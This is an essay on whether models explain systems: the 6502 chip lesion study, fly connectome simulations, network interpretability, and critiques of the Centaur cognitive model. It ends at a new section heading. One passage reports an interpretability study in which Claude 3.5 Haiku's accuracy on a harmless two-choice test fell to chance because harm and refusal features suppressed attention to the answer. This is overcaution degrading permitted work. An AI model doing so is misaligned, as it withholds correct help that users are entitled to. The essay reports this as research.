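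In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik joked about how his colleagues would try to repair a radio. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) moves the story to a computer. One of its characters collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer, and finds that the ones with a faulty picture all have damage to the video card. Her finding is correct and useful for repairs, but she still doesn't know how a video card produces a picture.

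### The chip and its three games

The MOS 6502 is a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I computer, and a nearly identical version ran Atari's video game console. A group called Visual6502 dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches. Their map was accurate enough for a simulation to run the original games. Jonas and Kording therefore had a complete connectome and could record every transistor at once and break any part.

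They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play, so each game started up and ran for ten seconds without a player.

Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals that switch on the right circuits, carries it out and fetches the next one. An instruction might add two numbers held in registers, which are small stores inside the chip. The circuit that adds them is made of one-bit adders, each adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead anyone to this description.

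### Seven analyses

They began with the chip's connectome, using an algorithm that sorts cells into types by their connections. In the region around three of the registers, it separated transistors that store a value from transistors that mostly invert a signal, and it found a group that controls the registers' access to a shared data line. These groups do differ in function, but they are not equivalent to cell types, because the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and they do not show that the chip follows stored instructions.

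Jonas and Kording then lesioned the chip by forcing each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published numbers add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Suppose that damaging one of the 186 transistors stops only Donkey Kong. Still, no part of the chip is devoted to that game. The chip reads the game's instructions from a cartridge, and its transistors perform small general operations, such as adding one column of a sum. Imagine a fault that prevents a carry from the eights column to the sixteens column. In binary, 8 + 8 is 1000 + 1000 = 10000, but the faulty chip gets 0. It still adds 4 and 3 correctly, because 100 + 011 = 111 needs no carry. If Donkey Kong is the only game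 tested that needs that carry before its first frame, only Donkey Kong fails. The transistor is necessary for starting the game but not specialised for it, and the same fault would ruin many other programs.

The 1,565 transistors whose damage had no effect could be just as misleading. Some may matter only later in a game, or for instructions that these games never use. Forcing a transistor on also changes nothing if it would have been on anyway.

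For the third analysis, Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single preferred level and others with a more complicated pattern. None of the five examples in the paper has a direct role in setting the brightness. They probably seemed tuned to it because both their activity and the picture changed from one stage of the game to the next.

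They also looked at 64 transistors together. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, as independent transistors would be, but the number that switched at the same moment differed greatly from what independent transistors would produce. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in nerve cells and have taken it as a clue to how the cells interact, but in the chip it arises from very simple interactions.

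Averaging the activity over patches of the chip gave signals that looked much like brain waves, with different rhythms in different regions. The mix of frequencies resembled one that some neuroscientists interpret as a sign that the brain organises itself near a tipping point between order and disorder, but there is little reason to believe this of a processor. The chip's rhythms are by-products of the computation and reveal almost nothing about how information flows.

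To estimate which regions influence which, Jonas and Kording used a method called Granger causality. Region A "Granger-causes" region B if A's past activity improves a prediction of B's activity that already uses B's own past:

B(*t*) = Σ *a*(*k*) × B(*t* − *k*) + Σ *b*(*k*) × A(*t* − *k*), with *k* from 1 to 20

If the second sum clearly improves the prediction, the method counts A as an influence on B. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But for Donkey Kong it also wrongly found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

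The last method reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns over time, so that each transistor's activity was roughly a weighted sum of the six. Jonas and Kording compared these patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. The method had found real signals, but knowing only about these two would not tell a person what the chip was computing. Brain researchers also have no such list of known signals to compare their patterns with.

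### Is a chip a fair stand-in for a brain?

Jonas and Kording accept that the 6502 differs from a brain in ways that call for caution. A small team designed the chip in a few years, whereas brains evolved, and the chip is free of noise and cannot reorganise itself after damage. But they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand than a brain. Researchers can observe and alter every part of it, and it has one kind of component, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron.

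This reply is good on noise and complexity but weaker on organisation. A processor can run any program, so Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in the instructions it reads, not in its circuits. A circuit that does one job, such as the barn owl's delay lines, may be much easier to identify from anatomy and recordings.

The three games were also poor experiments because Jonas and Kording could not control what changed in the picture. Hubel and Wiesel moved the bar of light themselves, so they could tell whether a cell was responding to the bar's angle or to something else that changed at the same time. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they would have learned more from the lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as an addition.

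Well-chosen tasks can make damage much more informative. Brenda Milner found that H.M., a patient who could form almost no new lasting memories, got better from day to day at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, although he did not remember having practised. His operation had spared one kind of learning and severely impaired another, so the two must depend at least partly on different tissue. Milner could draw this conclusion because her tasks differed in a way that mattered to a theory of memory, whereas the differences between Donkey Kong and Pitfall don't matter to a theory of processors.

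The chip study is therefore strong evidence against collecting large amounts of data and expecting standard analyses to produce an explanation, but much weaker evidence against using recordings and lesions to test a specific hypothesis.

### Studying the behaviour first

*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) argues that researchers should usually break a behaviour into its component parts before they look for its basis in neurons. Experiments on a circuit can show that it causes a behaviour, but not what steps the behaviour involves. Neuroscientists often obscure this gap with verbs such as "underlies" and "mediates".

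One of their examples is the slow movement of people with Parkinson's disease. A loss of dopamine causes it, but this alone does not explain why less dopamine should make people slower. Experiments on patients' movements suggested that the disease distorts how they weigh effort against accuracy, which leaves them less motivated to move fast. Other researchers later found cells in mice whose activity followed the vigour of movement, and suppressing these cells made the mice move less vigorously. Researchers could make sense of this result because of the earlier work on patients. The barn owl is another example, since physiologists found the delay lines decades after Jeffress had worked out what to look for.

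Krakauer and colleagues would study the video games in the same way. An engineer could first work out what a game has to do, such as keep the score, move the characters and respond to the joystick, and then ask how the chip does each one. This would be better than studying ten seconds of a game that nobody is playing, but it might not reveal the chip's cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions. The original arcade version of Pong had no processor, only circuits built for that game, and a player could not have discovered this by playing it.

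They also want experimenters to use natural behaviours. In *But What Behavior?*, Froemke (2026) replies that rodents and humans adapt to so many environments that they may have no native habitat and no behaviour that is natural in this sense. He would rather measure which behaviours help animals survive and reproduce.

Buzsáki (2020), in *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*, makes a more basic objection. Neuroscientists inherited words like "memory" from everyday psychology, and they often use the same word both for what they want to explain and for the explanation. The brain's divisions may not match these words, so he would start from the brain's activity instead. Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, consider him too pessimistic about psychology and reject a research programme that puts the brain's physical workings first.

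The chip partly supports both sides. "Playing Donkey Kong" describes its behaviour well but matches no part of the hardware, which is Buzsáki's worry. But starting from the transistors' activity did not produce better concepts. Jonas and Kording remark that a researcher who already knew about adders could have searched the chip for one.

### What a wiring diagram can predict

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* nevertheless describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, its neural activity and its behaviour as unresolved. Results from the fruit fly, whose brain is several hundred times larger, are more encouraging.

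Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,400 neurons of the fly's brain. Every simulated neuron is the same leaky integrate-and-fire cell. The connectome provides the number of synapses between each pair, and each neuron excites or inhibits others according to the transmitter that software predicts for it. The researchers took the remaining values from earlier studies, except for the strength per synapse, which they set themselves. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses must act at once to make a resting cell fire.

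When researchers activated a fly's simulated sugar-tasting cells, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube) fired every time. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model predicted that activating 11 of these types would lift the proboscis, and it was right about 10. It predicted no movement for the other 95 and was wrong about 4. Overall, 101 of the 106 predictions were correct, or 95%, but always predicting "no movement" would have been right 92 times, or 87%. The more impressive result is that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that lifted the proboscis, with only one false positive. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues tested, 91% were correct, or 84% without this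 experiment.

Some correct predictions were not obvious from the map. Two groups of touch-sensitive cells in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the simulation, only the first group strongly activated this neuron, although the map might lead a reader to expect that both would. Recordings from flies confirmed the prediction. Three inhibitory neurons blocked the second group's signal in the simulation, which may explain the difference, but the researchers had not yet tested this in flies.

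The model's failures follow from what it leaves out. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so switching off an inhibitory neuron cannot release another cell from inhibition. This probably explains why the model missed a cell type called Phantom, which seems to work by inhibiting an inhibitor. The model also has no neuropeptides, chemical signals that can act far from a synapse, and it missed a cell type called Usnea that seems to need them. It also leaves out the shapes of the cells and the direct electrical connections between them.

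*Connectomes*, a review of such maps, says that these simplifications limit simulations of this kind to predictions about populations of neurons. That seems a little too strict, because many of the successful predictions were about individual cell types. But Shiu and colleagues also did not trust the model's exact firing rates.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, handled the missing information differently. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's brain that detects visual motion. The connectome left 734 values unknown, such as how fast each type of cell responds. The team set these values by training the network with backpropagation to detect motion in film clips, without using any recordings from flies.

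They trained 50 networks from the same wiring and compared the ten best with 26 published studies. Experimenters already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to brightening or dimming light, and the ten networks' typical prediction was correct for all 32. The networks also correctly identified the two best-known families of motion-detecting cells. Good predictions required both the wiring and the training. Networks with the real wiring and random values still predicted the responses to brightness, but did badly on the direction of motion. Trained networks that had only the average connections between cell types also did badly.

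But the wiring and the task together did not determine a single mechanism. One type of cell, T4c, responds to upward motion in real flies. In some of the 50 networks it did the same, in some it responded to downward motion, and in some it had no preferred direction. The average error on the motion task was 5.297 for the networks with upward-preferring cells and 5.316 for those with downward-preferring cells, a difference of less than half a per cent. In the downward-preferring group, two types of neuron that feed into T4c had also swapped their responses to brightening and dimming. Knowing T4c's true direction from recordings was therefore enough to choose the networks that also modelled these inputs correctly.

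Lappalainen and colleagues also tested their method on artificial networks whose workings they knew, as Jonas and Kording had recommended. They built networks that read handwritten digits, then trained new networks on the same task, keeping only the wiring of the originals. The activity of matching units in the old and new networks had a typical correlation of 0.85 when each network had 10% of the possible connections, but only 0.38 when it had 80%. The method therefore suits sparsely connected brains like the fly's. It also works well on densely connected networks if researchers can estimate the strength of each connection.

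Both fly models needed knowledge that was not in the map. Shiu and colleagues knew which cells taste sugar and which motor neuron lifts the proboscis. Lappalainen and colleagues knew from decades of experiments that their circuit detects motion. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the wiring to predict that six little-understood cell types respond to the angle of an edge, but physiologists had known to look for this property since Hubel and Wiesel.

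A newer map covers both the fly's brain and its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* reports that the main influences on motor neurons come from sensory cells in the same part of the body, and that longer connections link these local loops. This is evidence against the view that everything passes through one central pathway for perception, decision and movement. Still, a map shows only which routes exist, so researchers need recordings to find out when a fly uses them.

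### Networks with every part in view

Researchers have better access to artificial neural networks than to a fly's brain. They can read every weight, record every unit on any input, change any value and run the same case again. One objection to the chip study, that engineers designed the chip, does not apply to these networks, because their internal organisation came from training. However, explanations of a large language model are harder to check. Engineers know how the 6502 works, but researchers have no known correct explanation of a large language model to compare theirs with, so they can only test what their explanation predicts.

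A small investigation in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) shows how this can work. The language model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. They traced the drop to the network's attention operation, which determines how much each part of the text affects the processing of another part. An internal pattern linked to harm and another linked to refusal combined to reduce attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal pattern raised accuracy to 93%.

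Suppressing one internal pattern is a kind of lesion. Unlike the Donkey Kong lesions, this experiment compared two conditions that differed by one sentence, and the researchers used a proposed pathway to predict what the intervention would do. They present the work as preliminary. It explains one narrow behaviour and does not show that the same pattern controls refusal in ordinary conversations.

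Explaining a whole model is much harder. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how such networks work internally, long aimed to break them down into understandable components and describe how these interact. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had shifted substantially towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within about 18 months. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). These decisions do not prove that the original goal is impossible. Lindsey gives practical reasons, including the need to investigate cases in which AI systems had misbehaved and the concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

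*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, is more optimistic. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same unit, partly because a famous unit in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames fixable problems in that network's design and in the tools for studying it. Almost no units in its last layer had made sense, but after ordinary design improvements 99 to 100% did. He now thinks researchers can understand most units even in the largest models.

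Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers will have a much better list of parts, but the chip study suggests that such a list is not enough to explain how a system computes. Engineers know exactly what each of the 6502's transistors does, but they understand the chip because they also know how transistors form adders and registers, and how these run a program. Cammarata studies circuits as well as single units, so his approach could eventually provide this kind of knowledge too.

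With full access to a system's parts, researchers can copy it exactly, predict its output by running the copy, and test any claim about cause and effect. They still have to decide which parts to group together, what each group is for, and which details they can ignore. The chip's designers supplied those answers, but for a trained network or a brain, researchers have to propose the answers themselves and can use an exact copy only to test them.

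## Can a model that predicts behaviour explain how people think?

Jonas and Kording could record every transistor in their chip, but psychologists usually have only a person's answers and the time each answer took. These data are often enough to rule out some mental procedures, but rarely enough to identify the one the person used.

### What response times can separate

Saul Sternberg's experiment on memorised digits shows both. The eight participants' average response time in milliseconds, for a list of *n* digits, was:

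response time = 397.2 + 37.9 × *n*

The 397.2 milliseconds cover everything that does not depend on the length of the list, such as seeing the test digit and pulling a lever to answer "yes" or "no".

The results ruled out the most obvious way of searching a list, which is to check the digits one by one and stop at a match. People searching this way would check only about half the list on "yes" trials, so each extra digit would add about 19 milliseconds to a "yes" and 38 to a "no". Instead, each digit added about the same to both, so Sternberg concluded that people check the whole list even after finding the digit. This could save time if comparing a digit is faster than stopping to see whether it matched.

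But the same line also fits James Townsend's alternative, in which people check all the digits at once with a fixed supply of effort. In 1995 Townsend and Georgie Nozawa described a more powerful test, in which the experimenter makes individual checks harder and measures how the delays combine. Suppose an easy check takes 50 milliseconds at full effort, a hard one takes 80, and a person has to finish two checks:

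| Procedure | Both easy | One hard | Both hard | Both hard − 2 × one hard + both easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 100 | 130 | 160 | 0 |
| At once, independently | 50 | 80 | 80 | −30 |
| At once, sharing a fixed supply of effort | 100 | 130 | 160 | 0 |

If the two checks run independently at the same time, a second hard check adds no time, because both finish together. The test can therefore distinguish this procedure from checking one at a time. But it cannot detect shared effort, because checks that need 50 and 80 milliseconds of full effort take 130 milliseconds in total, however the person divides the effort between them.

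In 2004 Townsend and Mario Fifić applied this kind of test to memory search. Some people seemed to check the items one at a time and others all at once. Sternberg's average may therefore combine people who use different procedures, a problem with averages that Newell had warned about.

### Matching outputs and matching procedures

In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two ways a program can match a person. A program is weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs. It is strongly equivalent if it also uses the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. A child who adds by carrying digits and a machine that adds by counting upwards are only weakly equivalent, because they get the same answers, such as 62 for 37 plus 25, by different procedures.

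Pylyshyn thought response times could be evidence of strong equivalence, because a program that follows a person's procedure should need more steps for the problems that take the person longer. But response times can mislead if they depend on what people believe about the task. In 1978 Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues asked people to memorise a map of an imaginary island and then picture moving between two places on it. People took longer to cover longer distances, as they would if they were scanning a picture in their heads. Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon found that distance did not affect response times when people only had to say in which direction one place lay from another. Pylyshyn argued that Kosslyn's participants had been imagining a journey, and had taken more time over longer ones because they knew that longer journeys take more time.

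### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a language model built to predict human behaviour, as a step towards the unified theory of cognition that Newell had called for.

They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with about 70 billion weights. They assembled a dataset called Psych-101 from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They rewrote each experiment as text. A transcript gives the instructions and describes each trial in a sentence or two, for example stating which button the person pressed and how many points it earned. Most of the experiments are about learning and decision-making.

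The researchers kept Llama's original weights fixed and trained a set of added weights, equal in number to 0.15% of the originals. They trained the model to predict only the participants' responses in the text. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics chip.

The model was trained on data from 90% of the participants and tested on the other 10%. The score is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, so lower is better. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64%, and 0.56 to 57%.

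| Test | Centaur | Llama | Established cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Game with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

In the two-step task, a player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to one planet but sometimes to another. The player then picks an alien, who may hand over treasure. After finding treasure, a player who simply repeats rewarded choices will take the same spaceship again, while one who thinks about the routes will switch if the flight was unusual. Centaur was trained on the spaceship story and tested on one about magic carpets. Its training data included games with two options and with more than three, but no games with exactly three and no logical reasoning tasks.

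In experiments it was trained on, Centaur predicted participants' behaviour better than the established cognitive model in all but one of the cases where such a model existed. But the comparison put the cognitive models at a disadvantage. Psychologists normally fit such a model to each participant, whereas Binz and colleagues used one set of parameter values for everyone. Centaur could use the transcript to adapt its predictions to each participant. In the three-option game, the cognitive model used values fitted to a two-option game, and its score of 0.98 was only slightly better than the 1.10 expected from guessing.

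Binz and colleagues also let Centaur make its own choices, feeding each one back into the transcript. On the two-step task, some runs repeated rewarded choices, some took account of the routes and some did both, and people vary in the same way. The team reported that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans better than Llama's, although the training had used no brain data.

Other scientists disagreed about what Centaur's results meant. Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, told The New York Times (2025) that it was the first model to do all these kinds of tasks just as a human subject would. Olivia Guest of Radboud University called prediction "a red herring", because the researchers had built the model without using a theory of cognition.

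### Predicting choices without the instructions

If Centaur predicts choices by working through a task as a person would, its predictions should depend on information about the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. In one version, they deleted the instructions but kept the record of the trials. In another, they deleted everything except the sequence of buttons the person pressed. In a third, they replaced the instructions with an instruction to always answer "J".

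Without instructions, or with the false order, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks. With only the sequence of buttons, it did so on two. It always did better with the original text, so it makes some use of the missing information. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu had reported a similar result after removing crucial information from the instructions.

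Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions, since a model that did would have answered "J" every time. This inference is doubtful because Centaur was trained only to predict what participants did, and the transcripts showed participants pressing other buttons. A person asked to predict the next button might sensibly ignore the instruction to press "J" too.

The result with only the buttons is more damaging. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, and on two tasks these patterns were enough for Centaur to beat models of how people learn and decide. A model can therefore score better without better explaining the process the experiment was designed to study. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that four tasks were too few to refute the broader programme,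 but that Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof.

Two of Centaur's creators have called for stricter controls in tests of AI. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025), which they wrote with a psychologist at Cambridge, cites the case of Clever Hans, a horse in the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic until it turned out that his owner was unconsciously giving him cues.

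### When Centaur plays alone

A model can predict a person's next choice well and still behave very differently from that person. Suppose someone chooses option A 55 times and then option B 45 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice is wrong only once in 99 predictions. But if the model makes the choices itself, it never switches, because it always repeats its own last choice.

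*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models predict choices with how they behave when they choose for themselves. In one game, option 1 paid out 80% of the time and option 2 paid out 20%, until the odds swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted choices in this game better than Llama did. But when each model played the game itself, Centaur adapted less clearly than Llama, and in some runs it kept choosing the option that now paid out less often. The choices the models predicted came from a simple learning model rather than from people, although earlier experiments had shown that people switch within several trials.

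Namazova and colleagues also used human data from a second game, the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted these choices about as well as a cognitive model, but it did not show the effect when it played alone. This seems to contradict Binz and colleagues, who had found that Centaur earned about as many points as people in the same game and explored in a similar way. But the two groups used different measures. Binz and colleagues looked at total points and an estimate of how much uncertainty attracted the player, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often the player chose the better option as the game went on. A model could match people on the first two measures but not on the third.

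The last test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. Players must discover a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more errors than people, and a specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did.

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested whether Centaur would behave in ways no person could. It could recall 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and they could get it to give reaction times of 1 millisecond. Science (2025) reported both problems among the reasons critics gave for not trusting Centaur to explain cognition. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers, Puebla and colleagues, 2025) argues that the model lacks even the most basic limits of the human mind. A theory of short-term memory should predict that people will fail with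 long lists even without an example to learn from, so the tests are relevant even if, as a defender could reply, they go far beyond Centaur's training data.

### The missing mechanism

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, made a more general objection. Several of them work on cognitive architectures such as ACT-R, the programs inspired by Newell. These architectures all rule out some kinds of behaviour, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones. Centaur could learn that false pattern as easily as the true one if it were in the training data. If Centaur's predictions failed, researchers would not know which claim about the mind to give up, because the model contains none. Orr and colleagues nevertheless praised Psych-101 and the collaboration that produced it.

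They also questioned whether Centaur does the same tasks as people. In one experiment, 463 people pressed a button when they saw one colour and did nothing when they saw another. A person in Centaur's position would have to read about 135,000 of other people's responses and then fill in the rest. Nobody has tried this, but that person would surely be doing something quite different from reacting to a colour.

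This makes it hard to use response times as Sternberg did. Some transcripts include times, and Centaur can produce a plausible number of milliseconds, but that number is predicted text. The time Centaur takes to run depends on the computer. Binz and colleagues instead used Centaur's uncertainty about each choice, since people take longer when they are less certain. Statistical models using this measure accounted for 87% of the variance in response times, compared with 77% using the cognitive models' uncertainty. But the measure is calculated entirely from the probabilities Centaur gives to the choices, so it contains no separate evidence about the steps involved.

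In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026), the same group applied Pylyshyn's idea of strong equivalence. They imagined a demon that can infallibly identify the procedure used in any experiment. The demon would find that Centaur always uses the same procedure, which is to read the start of a story about a participant and continue it. All 12,720 possible pairs of the 160 experiments would count as identical, so Centaur would not be general at all.

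This argument is too broad, because it would also imply that a brain does only one thing, turning signals from the senses into signals to the muscles, whether its owner is playing chess or catching a ball. Centaur may well work differently in different experiments. Researchers could find out by examining its internal activity, as Binz and colleagues suggested and as Anthropic's researchers have done with Claude.

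*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between functional and structural models. A functional model matches what a system does, as an aeroplane matches a bird in being able to fly, while a structural model also matches how the system does it. The paper treats the distinction as a matter of degree, because a perfect structural model of a person would be another person.

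To place Centaur on this scale, they took four requirements from theories of how people do the two-step task. A player should learn from each reward immediately, use the routes to plan, remember the first choice until the reward arrives, and have a limited memory. They judged that Centaur met only the requirement to remember the first choice, and gave it 0.17 out of 1 for structure. It scored 0.96 for matching behaviour and 0.37 for breadth, for a weighted total of 0.42.

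The total depends on how they weighted the scores, and at least one of their judgements is debatable. They decided that Centaur does not learn during the task because its weights stay fixed. But its predictions change as the transcript grows, and a person might also learn partly by keeping recent rewards in mind. The separate scores are more useful than the total because they show how much a model's results for behaviour and structure can differ.

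Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to match Centaur's score with five general-purpose language models that had no special training on psychology experiments. On the two-step task, where lower scores are better, these models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51 and better than the cognitive model's 0.61. But the researchers had given them a file showing which aliens would hand over treasure on the current trial, which no participant could have known. When the researchers removed this information for two of the models, their scores rose to 0.67 and 0.69, about the same as the 0.69 from guessing. The experiment therefore shows that a system can get a humanlike score by using information the participants didn't have, but not that ordinary language models can match Centaur on equal terms.

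### A tool for finding theories

Centaur's creators have since accepted several of these points. In *Toward an automated science of the mind*, Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that such models may rely on shortcuts, drift towards average behaviour and produce plausible results for the wrong reasons. They recommend using the models to generate hypotheses faster, then testing those hypotheses on people.

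In an example from the original paper, participants chose between two fictional products, each rated by four experts whose reliability ranged from 60% to 90%. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, was given the data and generated the hypothesis that people count the approvals and let the most reliable expert break ties. This rule fitted the choices better than three established strategies, but not as well as Centaur.

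Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed. In each case, the person had picked the product that had fewer approvals but was approved by a more reliable expert. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two strategies, counting approvals and following the best expert. The result was a short equation that a psychologist can read, and it did as well as Centaur, a network with 70 billion weights. The equation scored 71.7 and Centaur scored 72.5 on a measure that penalises extra adjustable values, where lower is better.

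In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) later automated the whole process, with another language model revising the equations. After five rounds, the equations scored 80.7 on average, and the best one again scored 71.7.

This seems a good use for Centaur, because it shows psychologists which choices are predictable even when their own theory cannot predict them. But if Centaur relies on people's habits, such as pressing the same button twice, the gaps it reveals in the theory may have little to do with how people weigh evidence. The new equation also matches only people's choices, which could come from averaging the two strategies on every trial or from using one on some trials and the other on the rest. But psychologists can work out what each possibility implies, for example about which ratings people look at first, and test it.

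Some researchers think that language models could themselves be theories of how people think. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) used an experiment in which people learn an invented word, such as "wudsy", by seeing which shapes it applies to. The best existing models of this learning search through rules built from "and", "or", "not" and similar operations. Language models fitted people's answers at least as well and made different predictions about the rules people infer, so they probably don't just implement the older theory. Loo and colleagues suggest that language models may contain a new account of logical concepts. To state that account, researchers would still have to find out what operations the networks use.

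### Controlled experiments on vision

Bowers and his colleagues had already made a similar argument about vision in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2022), which examined the claim that deep neural networks are the best models of how people recognise objects. The evidence for this claim came mostly from benchmarks, which score a network on how well it labels a large set of photographs or predicts people's responses to them. But features tend to occur together in photographs. An elephant's outline usually appears with its skin, so a network that uses the skin can predict the answers of a person who uses the outline. To find out which feature each one uses, an experimenter has to change one feature and keep the other the same.

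Robert Geirhos and colleagues did this in a well-known study from 2019. They made images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and counted how often people and networks went by the shape:

shape preference = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People chose the shape 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, did so 22% of the time. When the researchers trained the same network on pictures repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture unreliable, it chose the shape 81% of the time. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training data.

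The 2019 result is out of date as a general claim about neural networks, but it is still often cited as one. Voudouris and colleagues, for example, wrote in 2025 that such networks rely mostly on superficial features such as textures. In 2023, however, a Google vision network with 22 billion weights reached a shape preference of 87%, and Imagen, an image generator adapted to label pictures, reached 99%. In a 2024 study of models that handle both pictures and text, researchers moved one model's shape preference between 49% and 72% just by changing the wording of the question. A 2025 study disputed the original interpretation, finding that standard convolutional networks depend mainly on small pieces of shape rather than on texture.

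A network can also share people's strong preference for shape without processing shape as they do. Nicholas Baker and James Elder tested this in 2022 by cutting animal silhouettes in half, flipping one half and rejoining the two. This kept most of the local outline but ruined the overall shape. People became much worse at recognising the animals, while the networks were largely unaffected.

Gaurav Malhotra, Marin Dujmović and Bowers taught people and networks to sort unfamiliar figures that differed in shape and in another feature, such as the colour of a small patch. People concentrated on shape and often overlooked the other feature, even when it was a better guide. Networks used the other feature more as it became more reliable, including networks first trained to prefer shape. People and networks may therefore prefer shape for different reasons, which the images of cats with elephant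 skin could not have revealed.

The journal that published *Deep problems* also published more than two dozen replies. Bradley Love and Robert Mok compared Bowers's approach to the style of psychology that Newell had criticised in 1973. They thought the first test of a model should be whether it can do the task, and that Bowers's approach would replace networks that can recognise objects with toy models that reproduce a list of laboratory findings. Tal Golan and colleagues argued that deep networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so an experiment can refute a particular network but not the whole approach.

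Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) responded to their critics in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*. They agreed that deep networks would have an important role in modelling vision, but disagreed with many of the critics about how to judge whether a network resembles a person.

Golan had already shown one way to combine complete models with controlled experiments. In 2020 he, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte generated images on which two networks confidently disagreed, such as one that the first network classified as a 3 and the second as a 7. They then asked people what they saw. At least one of the two networks must mispredict people's answers to such an image, so these images can reveal differences between networks that do equally well on ordinary ones. None of the networks they tested fully predicted people's answers, but those that recognised a digit by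 modelling how images of each digit are produced came closer than most of the others.

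## Does a model that predicts brain activity explain the brain?

Many different procedures could produce the answers people give, even when an experimenter chooses the questions well. Brain recordings add evidence about what happens between the question and the answer. Since about 2014, many neuroscientists have judged artificial networks by how well the activity inside them predicts such recordings. They call the statistical model that makes the prediction an encoding model.

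### Scoring a network against a brain

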